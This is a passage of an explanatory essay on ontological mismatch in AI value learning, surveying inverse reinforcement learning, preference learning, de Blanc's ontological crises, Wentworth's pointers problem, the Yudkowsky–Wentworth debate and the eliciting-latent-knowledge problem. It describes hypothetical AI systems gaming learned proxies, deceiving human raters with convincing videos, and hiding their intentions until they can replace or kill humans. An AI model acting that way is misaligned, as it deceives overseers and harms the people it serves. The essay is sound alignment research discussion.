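# Ontological mismatch between an AI learner and its human teachers in value learning

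## What it means for a learner and a teacher to divide the world differently

Value learning means getting an AI system to work out what people want from evidence such as their choices, ratings, instructions and other writing. Nobody knows how to specify most of what people care about by hand, which would be the obvious alternative. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that a system would have to learn its values because it is hard to say concretely what "beneficial behavior" means.

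In value learning, people are the teacher and the AI system is the learner. The teacher judges things like whether a table is clean, a driver is careful or a share of the juice is fair. The learner represents situations in its own way, which may or may not include anything that corresponds to a clean table. An ontology is the set of concepts, objects and distinctions that a mind or model uses to represent the world. An ontological mismatch is a difference between the two ontologies that leaves some of the teacher's concepts without a faithful counterpart in the learner's. The worry is that such a learner could agree with its teacher on every case the teacher shows it and still have learned something other than what the teacher meant.

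### Learning from behaviour and learning from ratings

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a system a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to situations and actions, and the system searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* defines the inverse problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The learner watches someone act, assumes that they act well by their own standards, and finds the rewards that would explain what they did.

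The setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a list of possible states, a list of actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. The teacher's behaviour and the learner's guesses about reward both refer to the same list of states, so the method assumes a common description of the world before learning begins. Abbeel and Ng made this assumption explicit in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where they treated the expert as maximizing a weighted sum of "known features". For driving, one of their examples, the features might be speed, lane and distance to the next car, and the algorithm has to find how much each matters. But suppose a driver brakes early because she doesn't want to frighten her passengers, and no feature tracks frightened passengers. The algorithm can then only look for the weights on speed and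 distance that come closest to reproducing her braking.

Learning from ratings asks less of the teacher, who only has to recognize good behaviour and need not demonstrate it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which clip was better. A neural network then learned a reward function that would predict the answers. In their model each clip gets a total reward, the sum of the rewards of its moments, and the chance that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

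exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)).

Two clips with equal total predicted reward are equally likely to be preferred, and a lead of one point raises a clip's chance to about 73 per cent. Meanwhile, the agent trained on the predicted reward and produced new clips, and the cycle repeated. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task whose reward is hard to write by hand.

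Nobody lists features in advance here. The method instead assumes that the teacher's preferences come from some function of the learner's own observations and actions (in the Atari games, of the last four observations). This is a weaker assumption than Abbeel and Ng's, since the network doesn't need a variable that means "backflip" as long as its scores are correct. It also means that no one has written down or checked the terms the network uses to score behavior. Current methods keep the same form. *PAWS* (2026), a preference-learning method for reinforcement learning, also has people compare short segments and trains a function that assigns a number to each state-action pair.

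### An ontology as the variables of a model

In value learning, a model's ontology is its set of variables, the things whose state it can represent. This is a narrower sense than in philosophy, where ontology is the study of what exists. A weather model with temperature, pressure and humidity at each point of a grid has no variable for "a good day for a picnic", though a person might work out from the numbers whether a day is one.

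Lang and Forré (2025) formalize this idea in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They assume that a person evaluates a course of events by a finite set of features, which are high-level properties the person cares about. The person's ontology is a function that takes a whole course of events and returns the strength of each feature in it. The value of the course of events is the sum of these strengths, each multiplied by how much the person likes that feature. For example, a robot might break a vase while tidying a room. If "floor clear" has strength 1 and a liking of +2, and "vase broken" has strength 1 and a liking of −10, the total value is −8.

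The usual reward function is a special case of this scheme, in which the person's features are the same states and actions that the model uses, so no translation is needed. The assumption that they match looks rather strong, because people do not judge a tidied room by adding up a score for each configuration of the robot's joints.

Lang and Forré also distinguish the ontology from the person's beliefs about which features are present. They recount an early experiment in which raters watching a video sometimes thought a robot hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of it, and so rewarded the wrong behaviour. This was a factual mistake, which can happen even when both parties share the concept of grasping. A better camera angle would have fixed it, but would not give a learner a concept it lacks.

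### Four ways in which ontologies can differ

In the simplest case, one side lacks a concept that the other has. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of young children who watch someone pour the same amount of liquid into a short wide glass and a tall thin one, and then believe the tall glass contains more. An adult has a concept of volume that a child does not yet have, so the two may have trouble agreeing on a fair division of juice even if both sincerely want one.

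Sometimes a learner and a teacher both have a concept, and even the same word for it, but draw its boundary in different places. Rane and colleagues cite an image classifier that learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs. The classifier and a person give the same answers when the wolves stand in snow and the dogs don't, but they give different answers for a wolf on a lawn.

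A third difference is how finely the learner and the teacher divide the world. Where one person sees a small brown bird, a birdwatcher sees a dunnock or a wren. A learner with finer categories than its teacher can rebuild the teacher's category by grouping species together, provided it finds out which ones to group, but a learner with coarser categories can't rebuild the birdwatcher's because it has thrown away the information that separates them.

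Finally, two representations can carry the same information in different forms. Anyone who can read a street map can work out the instruction "turn left at the church" from it, given a starting point and a direction of travel, even though the instruction isn't written there. The map contains the necessary information, but the user needs a procedure for turning it into directions. Neural networks often raise this difficulty because they represent things as patterns spread over many numbers. Rane and colleagues note that researchers have found it hard to match those patterns to concepts that people understand.

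Real cases mix these kinds. In another of Rane and colleagues' examples, an Aristotelian and a Newtonian physicist both talk about "motion". The Aristotelian uses the word in an account of changes of quality, while the Newtonian uses it in the mechanics of projectiles. They draw the concept's boundary differently, and most of the concepts around it differ too.

### The diamond example

Much of the discussion of these problems uses making diamonds as the example goal, though it sounds far from human values, because diamond seems to have a crisp definition: carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Any remaining difficulty therefore can't come from vagueness about what people want. *Ontology identification*, an entry in the reference pages of the online forum LessWrong, works through the example.

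Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about what is inside them. They build a system that models the world as a collection of tokens, one for each atom. A carbon atom is a token with the number 6, and each token comes with a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The goal is then easy to write, since the system only has to maximize the number of 6-tokens whose list contains exactly four other 6-tokens.

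Then the system learns more physics and adopts a better model, made of protons, neutrons and electrons. The new model has no 6-tokens, so the goal, read literally, refers to nothing, and the count is zero whatever the system does. A sensible person would conclude that carbon atoms are the ones with six protons in the nucleus, and would keep making diamonds. LessWrong calls this step "utility rebinding" and treats finding a general formula for it as an open problem.

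Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes two possible difficulties. The programmers might not know what diamond ultimately consists of, since there could be something beneath quarks, or they might know exactly what diamond is but not where to find it in the system's model. Soares and Fallenstein emphasize the second difficulty. The goal is defined in terms of atoms, but the world model is an arbitrary computer program that predicts observations well, and nobody has a rule for locating atoms in such a program. This is a severe form of the map-and-sentences problem. It can arise without new physics because, as the LessWrong entry points out, a system would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered anything new about what they are made of.

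Even a successful rebinding settles questions that the old goal left open. Like ordinary carbon, carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds, but it has two extra neutrons. The original goal doesn't determine whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts, because the 6-token had no neutrons. A similar question, raised on LessWrong, is whether a chimpanzee is a person once we know which parts of a human mind it has. In both cases, a concept that used to apply to wholes now has to apply to collections of parts, and someone has to decide the borderline cases according to their values.

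### De Blanc's procedure for carrying a goal across

An ontological crisis occurs when an agent's model changes and its goals no longer have a clear meaning. A human example from LessWrong is a believer who loses faith in God and finds that aims that made sense within the faith no longer do. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) examines how an artificial agent might get through such a crisis.

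De Blanc rejects defining the goal over the agent's sensory inputs, even though this would avoid the problem because the inputs stay the same when the model changes. His reason is that designers care about what happens in the world, and any incoming signal is only a proxy for that, which the agent may try to manipulate. The goal therefore has to be about states of the world, and the agent has to translate it when its model changes.

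He works with simple models, each with a finite number of hidden states, probabilities for how each action moves the agent between states, and probabilities for what the agent's sensors register in each state. The agent's sensors and actions are the same before and after the change. The procedure looks for a translation, φ, that turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one, and a second translation in the opposite direction. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states that φ assigns to it, weighted by their probabilities.

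A good translation between the old and new models preserves their predictions. Translating a state from the new model into the old one, predicting there what an action will do, and translating the prediction back should give the same result as predicting directly in the new model. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also give matching predictions of what the sensors will register. De Blanc adds up all the discrepancies, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another), and has a program adjust the two translations in small steps to reduce the total as far as it can.

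In his test case, an agent believes that a corridor has four places in a row. It can step left or right, and its sensors tell it only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five places. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end to the same end of the old corridor, the second place to the old second and the fourth to the old third. It split the new middle place almost evenly between the old second (0.503) and the old third (0.496). The translated goal gives a value of 1 to the right end and 0 to everything else, as one would hope.

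This is about the easiest case possible, since the right end has its own sensor reading. If the goal had been to stand on the second place from the left, the same numbers would give full value to the second place and roughly half value to the middle one. That may be reasonable, but it results from how well the two models predict each other, and the procedure does not check whether the middle place is the sort of thing the goal was about. This is the carbon-14 question again, and the method settles it by arithmetic. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, says it is not computationally tractable for large ontologies, and presents it as a starting point for work on the subject.

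### An objection: why should the agent ever change its ontology?

A critic in an online discussion of such crises objected that the kind of agent usually imagined would never have one. If designers state both the agent's beliefs and its goal in a single ontology, the agent cannot leave that ontology. When evidence fits it badly, the agent will either grow more and more confused or explain the evidence using the concepts it already has, and its goal will still apply unchanged.

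In the diamond example, an idealized agent with unlimited computing power can only consider universes made of classical atoms, and it is shown the results of quantum experiments. According to LessWrong's analysis, the simplest hypothesis available to it is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its camera. The agent then tries to maximize the diamonds in the universe that contains the computer, and it is unclear what it would actually do.

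So the objection seems right that agents of this type have no crisis, but their designers still don't get their diamonds. De Blanc's own practical suggestion is close to what the critic describes. The programmer states the goal in one comprehensible ontology, and a procedure translates it into all the others before anyone switches the agent on. Such an agent would never have to stop and reinterpret its goal, but its designers would still have to solve the translation problem, because they describe what they want in one ontology and the machine represents the world in another.

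### One mind with two models, or two minds

The problem of teacher and learner is harder than de Blanc's in several respects. De Blanc's agent has both models, can run either one to see what it predicts, and has an explicit statement of its old goal. A learner has its own model and some evidence about the teacher, usually behaviour or ratings, from which it would have to infer the teacher's concepts and values at the same time. Many combinations of the two could produce the same behaviour. De Blanc's method also requires both models to have the same sensors and actions, but a teacher and a learner have different ones.

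An agent that replaces its own ontology with a better one can discard the old one. A learner can't simply discard its teacher's model, even though its own may well be more accurate, because the teacher's values are stated in terms of the teacher's model. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) proves that this can prevent a person from choosing a correct reward function, even in small planning problems. In its setup, a person and a robot have different models of the same task, and the person chooses a reward function by checking that it produces the expected behaviour in the person's own model. For some pairs of models, no reward function that passes this check is also right in the robot's model. In the paper's example, the person is sure that a particular button leads to the goal. Any reward that would get the robot to the goal looks wrong to the person, because in the person's model it never produces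 the expected button press. The problem arises here from a disagreement about what a button does, which is simpler than a difference in concepts.

Unlike an abandoned model, a teacher can answer the learner's questions. An agent unsure what counts as carbon could ask its programmers. But LessWrong notes that the agent must still be able to find "the programmers" in its new model of the world. If the old model described them as made of carbon atoms, the agent faces the same problem in finding them.

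Standard inverse reinforcement learning mostly leaves out this difference, because it explains the teacher's behaviour in the learner's terms. Suppose a man takes antibiotics for a cold because he wants to get well and has a single concept, "infection", for what the learner divides into bacteria and viruses. If the learner assumes that he makes the same distinction, it can explain his choice only by wrongly supposing that he wants antibiotics for their own sake or that he slipped.

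## The case that mismatched concepts make learned values go wrong

The man who takes antibiotics for a cold shows how a learner can misread a single choice. Mistakes matter more once the learner has fitted all its teacher's feedback and starts to act on what it learned. The argument that it will then go wrong has five premises.

1. People value things as they conceive them. Their values are a function of things in their own model of the world, such as friends, forests and fair shares, most of which they infer and never observe directly.
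2. A teacher can give feedback on only finitely many cases.
3. The learner fits this feedback with the concepts it has, which may not include the teacher's.
4. Two concepts can agree on all of those cases and differ elsewhere, so a perfect fit does not show that the learner has the teacher's concept.
5. A system that searches hard for the plan that scores best by its learned values will tend to find plans on which the two concepts differ.

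If all five premises hold, a capable learner can agree with its teacher on every case in the feedback and still choose plans that the teacher would reject. It is widely accepted that feedback is finite and that two concepts can match on a finite set of cases but differ on others. People disagree about what human values refer to, how much a learner's concepts differ from its teacher's, and how a small error in a learned concept affects the plans that an extensive search selects.

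### The pointers problem

*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) gives the fullest treatment of the first premise. It models a person as a textbook rational agent, which has a causal model of the world, made of variables that influence one another, and picks the action with the highest expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). Most of the variables are latent, meaning that the agent never observes them directly but uses them to explain what it does observe. For example, a person infers that a tree is there from the light that reaches their eyes. People care about trees and friends, not patterns of light, so their values take latent variables as inputs.

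Someone whose friend went missing ten years ago may hope that the friend is living happily somewhere, and a convincing forged letter would not satisfy that hope. So her values seem to concern the actual world. But they depend on variables in her model of the world, and the world may contain nothing that matches them. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what a helpful AI should do for him.

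An AI could keep the person's model, including its mistakes, or use a better model and risk losing what the person cares about, as in the diamond example. Wentworth's "pointers problem" is to determine which functions of which variables, in the world or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in the person's model, and what "correspond" means. De Blanc's procedure was one attempt to solve this problem for an agent that has both models.

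Feedback does not solve this problem. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In some of these worlds a genocide is taking place in a distant country, but the pictures won't show it unless the AI already treats it as worth showing. The person gives a low rank only to the worlds where mass graves appear on the news, so the AI learns to prefer worlds where the killing goes unreported. Wentworth describes this as mainly a confusion between a person's estimate of how good a world is and how good it really is. That makes it more like the case of the robot hand that only seemed to grasp the ball than like a missing concept. But to correct the estimate, the AI has to know what the person was estimating, which is the pointers problem again.

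Asking people to rank actions instead of worlds also has problems, because they cannot foresee all the effects of an action, and the action may not exist in their model of the world. A premodern farmer, for example, could not have given a sensible opinion on a plan to edit the genes of wheat. Watching what people do can also miss some of their values. Someone may care about the happiness of strangers whom her choices will never affect, so none of her choices can reveal that she cares.

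Wentworth does not think the problem is hopeless. The word "tree" picks out a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and even a mind with a very different model could notice that it can learn about other trees by examining one. If most of what people value consists of patterns like this, the first premise is true but fairly harmless, because a good learner's model would contain the same patterns.

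### What a hard search does to a small error

Suppose a household robot has to get the dining table clean as quickly as possible. Its learned concept of "clean" is an even surface with nothing on it. This differs from its owner's concept on only 1 in 1,000 of the plans the robot might consider, such as spreading a fresh cloth over the crumbs. These plans are quick, so suppose they all score higher than any plan that involves real cleaning.

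The owner's feedback could easily miss the error. If she judges 100 random plans, the chance that none of them exposes it is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. After 1,000 plans, it is still about 37 per cent.

The robot then considers *N* random plans and carries out the one with the highest score. It will choose a wrong plan whenever the *N* plans include at least one, and the chance of that is

1 − 0.999ᴺ.

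This is about 1 per cent with 10 plans, 63 per cent with 1,000 and 99.995 per cent with 10,000. The increase comes entirely from searching more plans, since the robot's concept of "clean" is equally accurate in all three cases.

This argument depends mostly on the assumption that wrong plans score highest. The table shows how the chance of a wrong choice changes when that assumption is weakened or dropped.

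| How the 1 in 1,000 wrong plans score | 10 plans | 1,000 plans | 10,000 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All above every correct plan | 1% | 63% | 99.995% |
| Half above every correct plan, half below | 0.5% | 39% | 99.3% |
| No differently from correct plans | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A longer search does no harm if the errors are unrelated to the scores. But it can do harm even if not every error raises a plan's score. If some fixed share of plans are both wrong and have scores that no other plan can beat, a long enough search will find one of them.

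There are two reasons to expect such plans. First, the things people value usually take effort or resources to bring about, and a plan that satisfies the learner's concept without the real thing can do without them, as the tablecloth does. Second, if each plan's score is its true value plus some error, picking the highest score favours both plans with high value and plans whose scores are greatly inflated by error. This is a form of Goodhart's law, according to which a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimizes the measure. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), a follow-up to Wentworth's post, treats this law as the reason the pointers problem is hard, and holds that an approximate value function is almost never good enough.

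"Almost never" seems too strong as a general claim. If the errors are small compared with the real differences between plans, the highest-scoring plan will be nearly as good as the best one. For example, a robot that sometimes mistakes a faint smear for a clean surface will leave some faint smears. The fifth premise therefore requires large errors that raise the score and that the search can find. A mismatch of concepts might well produce such errors, but a difference between two concepts doesn't guarantee them.

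### What would follow if AI concepts were wholly alien

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He argued in point 33 that an AI does not build its thoughts from the concepts people use and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He wrote that nobody knew what the language model GPT-3 was thinking, and that very likely little of its thinking would translate into human terms even if people could interpret the numbers inside the model.

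Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, traced most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that the world's structure leads many different kinds of mind to use roughly the same high-level concepts. A "delta" is his term for a small difference between two people's models of the world that accounts for many differences in their conclusions, as changing one parameter can alter a program's whole output. His best guess was that Yudkowsky rejects the hypothesis, and he worked out what he himself would believe if he rejected it too.

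In his reconstruction, people build goal-pursuing agents so powerful that humanity has almost nothing to bargain with. Human concepts have no faithful translation into the agents' ontology, perhaps because the translation would be too long to fit inside the system. Nobody can then give the agents human values, or even get them to follow instructions as people mean them. An agent might still have the goal of keeping humans around, but it would count anything that fits its own category as "humans", and it would replace actual people with something that also fits but needs fewer resources. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside a model, would find only loose correlations that fail in new conditions. More capable agents would have even stranger concepts. Once one of them optimized hard enough for the translation to break down, everyone would die. The agents would be clever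 enough to foresee this, so they would have reason to hide their intentions until then.

Wentworth would consider a 99 per cent probability of doom reasonable if Yudkowsky were basically right about the concepts. He put his credence in that at "maybe about 10-20%". Multiplying the two figures gives a roughly 10 to 20 per cent chance of catastrophe from this source alone, which is a large risk even though he thinks the hypothesis is probably false.

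Wentworth also acknowledges that he oversimplified, and that a faithful translation would more realistically be very long than impossible. Designers would then need very high precision to instil it. If a translation takes *k* bits to write in the learner's internal language, there are 2ᵏ strings of that length. One yes-or-no judgement can at best rule out half of the candidates, so a teacher using feedback alone needs at least *k* judgements to single out the right one. A concept of ten million bits would need at least ten million well-chosen answers, and ordinary feedback is much less efficient than that.

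A concept mismatch causes a problem that finite feedback alone does not. A robot that already has a concept of dirt, including dirt it can't see, might learn from a single correction that covering crumbs with a tablecloth doesn't count as cleaning. A robot without that concept would have to learn separately that covering them with a newspaper, a coat of paint or a new tabletop doesn't count either, and a long search will find a covering the owner has not yet thought of.

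One participant in the discussion of Wentworth's post argued that a wholly alien mind would be less dangerous than claimed. If it could not understand human concepts, it could not learn about electrons from human books. It would have to build up science from scratch through slow experiments, and it would be bad at manipulating people, who would have decades to switch it off. This seems a good reply to the extreme version of the claim, but it does not apply to a mind that shares people's concepts of physics and lacks their concepts of value. Such a mind is much closer to what Yudkowsky described when he joined the discussion.

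### Yudkowsky's reply: the mismatch is worst for reflective concepts

In a comment on Wentworth's post, Yudkowsky said he expected the mismatch to vary by subject. He expected an AI's ontology to noticeably resemble the human one where it is used to predict the natural world, and would not be surprised if it contained distinct thoughts about electrons. He expected less resemblance in concepts of action and of what things can be used for, and much larger differences in concepts that mix in facts about the AI's own internals.

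A concept is reflective if its boundary depends on facts about the mind that uses it. Yudkowsky's example was "easy to understand". An AI may have nothing that plays the role effort plays in a person. It might sort problems by how well seven different kinds of method work on them and have no general concept that matches the human one, though he allowed that this particular concept might be general enough for the AI to have a matching one. He considered human values heavily reflective, along with corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, so on this view the concepts that matter most for value learning are the least likely to match.

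Another participant suggested that "appealing" is also a reflective concept, while "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" are not. Martin Randall disagreed about "marriage". After a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest might say that the couple had never been married, while Randall would say that they had, because he and the priest give different weight to religion and law. A further commenter addressed why values should count as reflective, pointing out that much of what people want concerns their own experiences, such as being happy or free of pain, and control over their own futures. By contrast, a robot built to minimize the amount of blue in the universe has a goal that involves the robot only if it is blue.

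*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, a student essay from the University of Chicago, ranks concepts of nature in nearly the opposite order. It predicts that everyday categories such as dogs and tables will stay much the same as AI systems improve, because there may be no better way to identify a dog than by the features people already use. It expects theoretical concepts to become alien, since physicists have repeatedly replaced their basic terms as their theories improved. Since the ancient Greeks, people have changed their concepts of matter far more than their concept of a dog. The two positions are compatible if Yudkowsky's claim about electrons applies to an AI near the human level and the essay's prediction about physics applies to one well beyond it.

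The essay's third group is concepts that people invent for a purpose, such as the pawn in chess. Nobody would sort pieces of wood into pawns and other things before there was a game to play. A fair share of the juice seems closer to a pawn than to a dog, because the category exists for the sake of something people do together. If so, this is a second reason to think that a learner won't acquire some value concepts just by modeling nature well, and it doesn't depend on what goes on inside minds.

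Wentworth answered about a year and a half later. He agreed that an AI would not use "easy to understand" internally as a person does, but thought that "easy for a human to understand" might be a natural concept for any mind that has to predict humans. He had also come to doubt that corrigibility is reflective. Yudkowsky's way of pointing at it is reflective, since it involves asking what an AI would want from a second AI that it was building while prone to errors. But the behaviour this picks out might have a plain description that doesn't mention anyone's internals. Wentworth thought an AI would not need many reflective concepts anyway for the first uses he had in mind, which look like hard science and engineering.

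### From alien concepts to alien drives

Randall found a stark difference between Yudkowsky's 2024 comment, which refers to a "noticeable" resemblance to human concepts, and point 33 of the 2022 list, which says that nothing would translate. He avoided calling this a change of mind. Yudkowsky had described the list as a rant and wasn't happy with it, and comments written in conversation tend to be more modest.

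Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the subject in 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's online supplement emphasizes an AI's drives more than its concepts. One page, *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier to care about human concepts?*, accepts that some humanlike concepts may have "short words" in an AI's mental dictionary and so become tangled up in its drives. It argues that this doesn't help much, because a jumble of English words does not make a good set of drives for a superintelligence. Another page, *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?*, also expects an AI's motives to have little in common with human ones.

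*Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* keeps part of the reflective claim. Its example is an actress who learns to predict each drunk in a bar. She doesn't become drunk, and her predictions would get worse if she did. People predict an angry friend partly by letting themselves feel a little angry, which works because human brains share a basic structure. A language model doesn't share that structure, so it must learn about human minds from scratch. The actress still has to know a great deal about drunkenness, and the supplement warns against mistaking that knowledge for being drunk. This is a weaker claim about concepts than the one in the 2022 list, though the supplement still describes what underlies the model's humanlike behaviour as not very human at all.

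Joe Carlsmith replied to Yudkowsky and Soares in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*. He argued that current systems have to grasp what people mean by "helpfulness" and "honesty" at a very early stage. They could understand these concepts without being motivated by them, but he thought having them so early makes them more likely to shape the systems' motives. Evolution, by contrast, could not have aimed human motives directly at genetic fitness. Carlsmith's point weakens the third of the five premises, since the learner already has the right concept when feedback arrives. It leaves open whether training will settle on that concept or on a similar one that fits the same feedback.

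In his 2024 comment, Yudkowsky also doubted that machine learning can robustly point an AI at any goal its builders intend, even when a short translation exists. He guessed that this doubt accounted for more of his disagreement with Wentworth. Wentworth rejected that guess, since he did not expect ordinary training to point an AI reliably either. He placed his hopes in other methods, such as finding the part of a system that searches for plans and redirecting it. The two therefore appear to agree that a good translation would not be enough, but disagree about how likely one is to exist.

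### People also differ from one another

No two people have quite the same concepts. If a small mismatch is fatal, it should also be fatal when one person works for another, at least if the helper is powerful enough. A commenter made this argument to Yudkowsky, citing "be helpful" and "don't betray Eliezer" as phrases that two people may understand differently.

The main reply in the discussion was that human brains share an architecture, so people's reflective concepts should be similar. Where a person thinks of a task in terms of willpower, an AI might think in terms of power consumption or computing time. Another commenter added that an AI has different senses and means of acting. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who works on forecasting AI, accepted that this makes the difference one of degree. He asked how large a difference is too large, and why we should think the gap between AI and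 humans is large enough to cause serious trouble.

Nobody there gave a number, but the robot example suggests how to work one out. Suppose two people's concepts differ on only one plan in a million, and the plans on which they differ again score highest. A search through 1,000 plans would then go wrong about 0.1 per cent of the time, and a search through a million about 63 per cent of the time. A closer match would make a roughly proportionally longer search safe, but only a perfect match would make every search safe.

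A human assistant usually compares only a few plans, many of them familiar, and the employer can often see what he is doing. That may be why people get by with imperfectly shared concepts of a clean kitchen or a fair price. These conditions also make their success weak evidence about a much more powerful helper, human or not. The objection doesn't refute the argument, but the argument's defenders must show more than that the AI's concepts are different, because everyone's are. They need some reason to think the differences are large enough to matter given how much optimization the AI will do.

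### A good predictor of people needs variables for what they value

The strongest challenge to the reflective claim came from Lucius Bushnaq. He agreed that human values depend on human internals, but argued that human behaviour does too, so an AI that has to predict anything closely tied to human behaviour has to model those internals. People are enough like agents with goals that it is efficient to predict them that way, so an efficient predictor should contain fairly explicit variables for human values. Bushnaq extended this less confidently to what people would value after more reflection, since he can often predict what a growing cousin will come to care about.

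More generally, a concept can be reflective for the teacher but an ordinary empirical one for the learner. "Easy to understand" depends on the mind of whoever uses it, but "easy for humans to understand" describes a fact about humans, who are part of an AI's environment. Another commenter, Ebenezer Dukakis, imagined meeting an intelligent extraterrestrial species. He thought he could learn to predict what its members find easy to understand, and what they consider ethical, without using any of the machinery he uses to reflect on himself.

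A critic replied that what people pursue often differs from what they say they value, so there may be no single set of values to find. Bushnaq thought a good predictor would represent both, because people use their professed values to describe themselves and those descriptions affect what they do. He compared this with predicting students' mistakes on a mathematics problem, where knowing the right answer helps even if no student reaches it. The critic accepted that a superintelligence would understand all this, but doubted that either kind of value is coherent enough to guide action in circumstances far from any that people have known. Even a perfect match of concepts would not remove this problem, because it lies in the teacher's values.

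Playing devil's advocate, Wentworth gave a counterexample to the idea that prediction requires human concepts. An AI could in principle model the whole world as quantum fields. It would predict what people do, because its simulation would contain them, but it would not use concepts like "person" or "fair" in its reasoning. To give it a human goal, someone would have to specify that goal in terms of quantum fields. The example works only because it ignores how much computation the simulation would take. Bushnaq's argument is about efficient predictors, and any real system has to take shortcuts. We don't yet know whether those shortcuts would resemble the ones people use.

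Bushnaq didn't claim that the AI would share the values it represents, and saw little reason to expect that by default. He hoped for a good starting point, where researchers with better interpretability tools could find the variables for human values inside the model and then try to direct the system towards them. If he is right, the argument changes at its third premise. The learner would have several candidates for the teacher's concept, including "what people value" and "what people will approve of when asked". The danger would be that the feedback fits more than one of them, rather than that the learner lacks the concept.

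## Predicting the teacher's judgments without sharing the teacher's concepts

A learner with strange concepts might not need its teacher's concepts. If it can predict what she would say about any situation, it can use that prediction wherever the meaning of one of her words matters. The household robot may have no concept of dirt, but it could still predict that its owner would be annoyed to find crumbs under the tablecloth. On this view, a mismatch of concepts stops mattering once the learner is good enough at modelling people, and capable AI systems should be very good at that.

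A person's verdict depends on what she has seen. If there are crumbs under a cloth on the table and the owner never lifts it, she will say that the table is clean, and a robot that models her perfectly will predict that answer. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and his colleagues think that training on people's answers could easily produce a learner that predicts such verdicts, even though its builders wanted one that would mention the crumbs.

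### One video, two models

Christiano's formal version starts with an idealized person, whose model of the world has four parts:

- *S*, the possible histories of the world
- *P*, the probability of each history
- Ω, the possible observations, such as videos
- *O*, a rule that gives the observation each history would produce.

The answer to "How many objects are in the bag?" depends on which history in *S* occurred. The person watches a video *ω*, works out how likely each history is given that video, and uses those probabilities to answer the question.

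The AI has a model of the same form, with its own histories *S*′, probabilities *P*′ and rule *O*′, and it predicts the same videos. But its histories need not contain the things the question is about. In Christiano's example, the person thinks in terms of rigid objects, while the AI represents small parts that can move continuously between being separate and belonging to a whole, so the histories in *S*′ don't include a number of objects.

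To answer as intended, the AI needs a translation, *c*, that turns its own histories into the person's. Suppose the bag holds two marbles and a lump of clay. The AI's model lists the positions of thousands of parts and how firmly each one sticks to its neighbours. The translation groups the parts that stick together into three objects, so the AI answers "three". If someone pulls the clay in two, the bond between the halves weakens gradually, and *c* has to fix the point at which three objects become four. That point depends on how people count and is not part of the AI's physics.

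Another method needs no rule for grouping parts. The AI can take the video and compute what a person who saw it would conclude. The two methods are

intended answer = Answer(*q*, *c*(*P*′(*s*′ | *ω*)))

human's answer = Answer(*q*, *P*(*s* | *ω*)),

where *q* is the question and the bar means "given". The AI's own beliefs about the world do not appear in the second line. As long as the bag sits in plain view, both methods give three. But suppose a marble drops through a hole on the side away from the camera. The translation now finds two groups of parts in the bag. The second method still gives three, because a person who saw three things go in and nothing come out would say three.

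Christiano feared that training would favour the second method because it is simpler. It needs only a description of the person's model, while *c* might be very complicated. He called this argument shaky, since a good translation might also help to specify the person's model, which would offset some of the translation's own complexity.

Christiano worried less about concepts that people lack. Even a perfect translation discards whatever has no place in the person's model. If people know nothing of bacteria, a detailed account of an infection becomes "Alice is sick". More seriously, a translated history might show humans in control when tiny machines they never imagined actually control the world. He at first expected this to be a severe problem but came to think it probably isn't, because things people can't understand are a problem only if they have consequences people do understand. This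 fits the premise that people value things as they conceive them. But the argument helps only if someone tells people honestly about those consequences, which a learner using the second method would not do.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, turned this into a concrete training problem. An AI guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. Part of the AI, the predictor, uses images from a camera to predict what the camera will show after a proposed sequence of actions. The AI then carries out the sequence whose predicted video people would rate best. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people have to judge by the video. A sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake can look as good on video as one that stops a thief.

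The predictor must have the missing information in some form. Otherwise it could not predict that the camera will go on showing a diamond after the theft. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" calls this knowledge latent and tries to extract it with a reporter, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions in ordinary language. People can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer.

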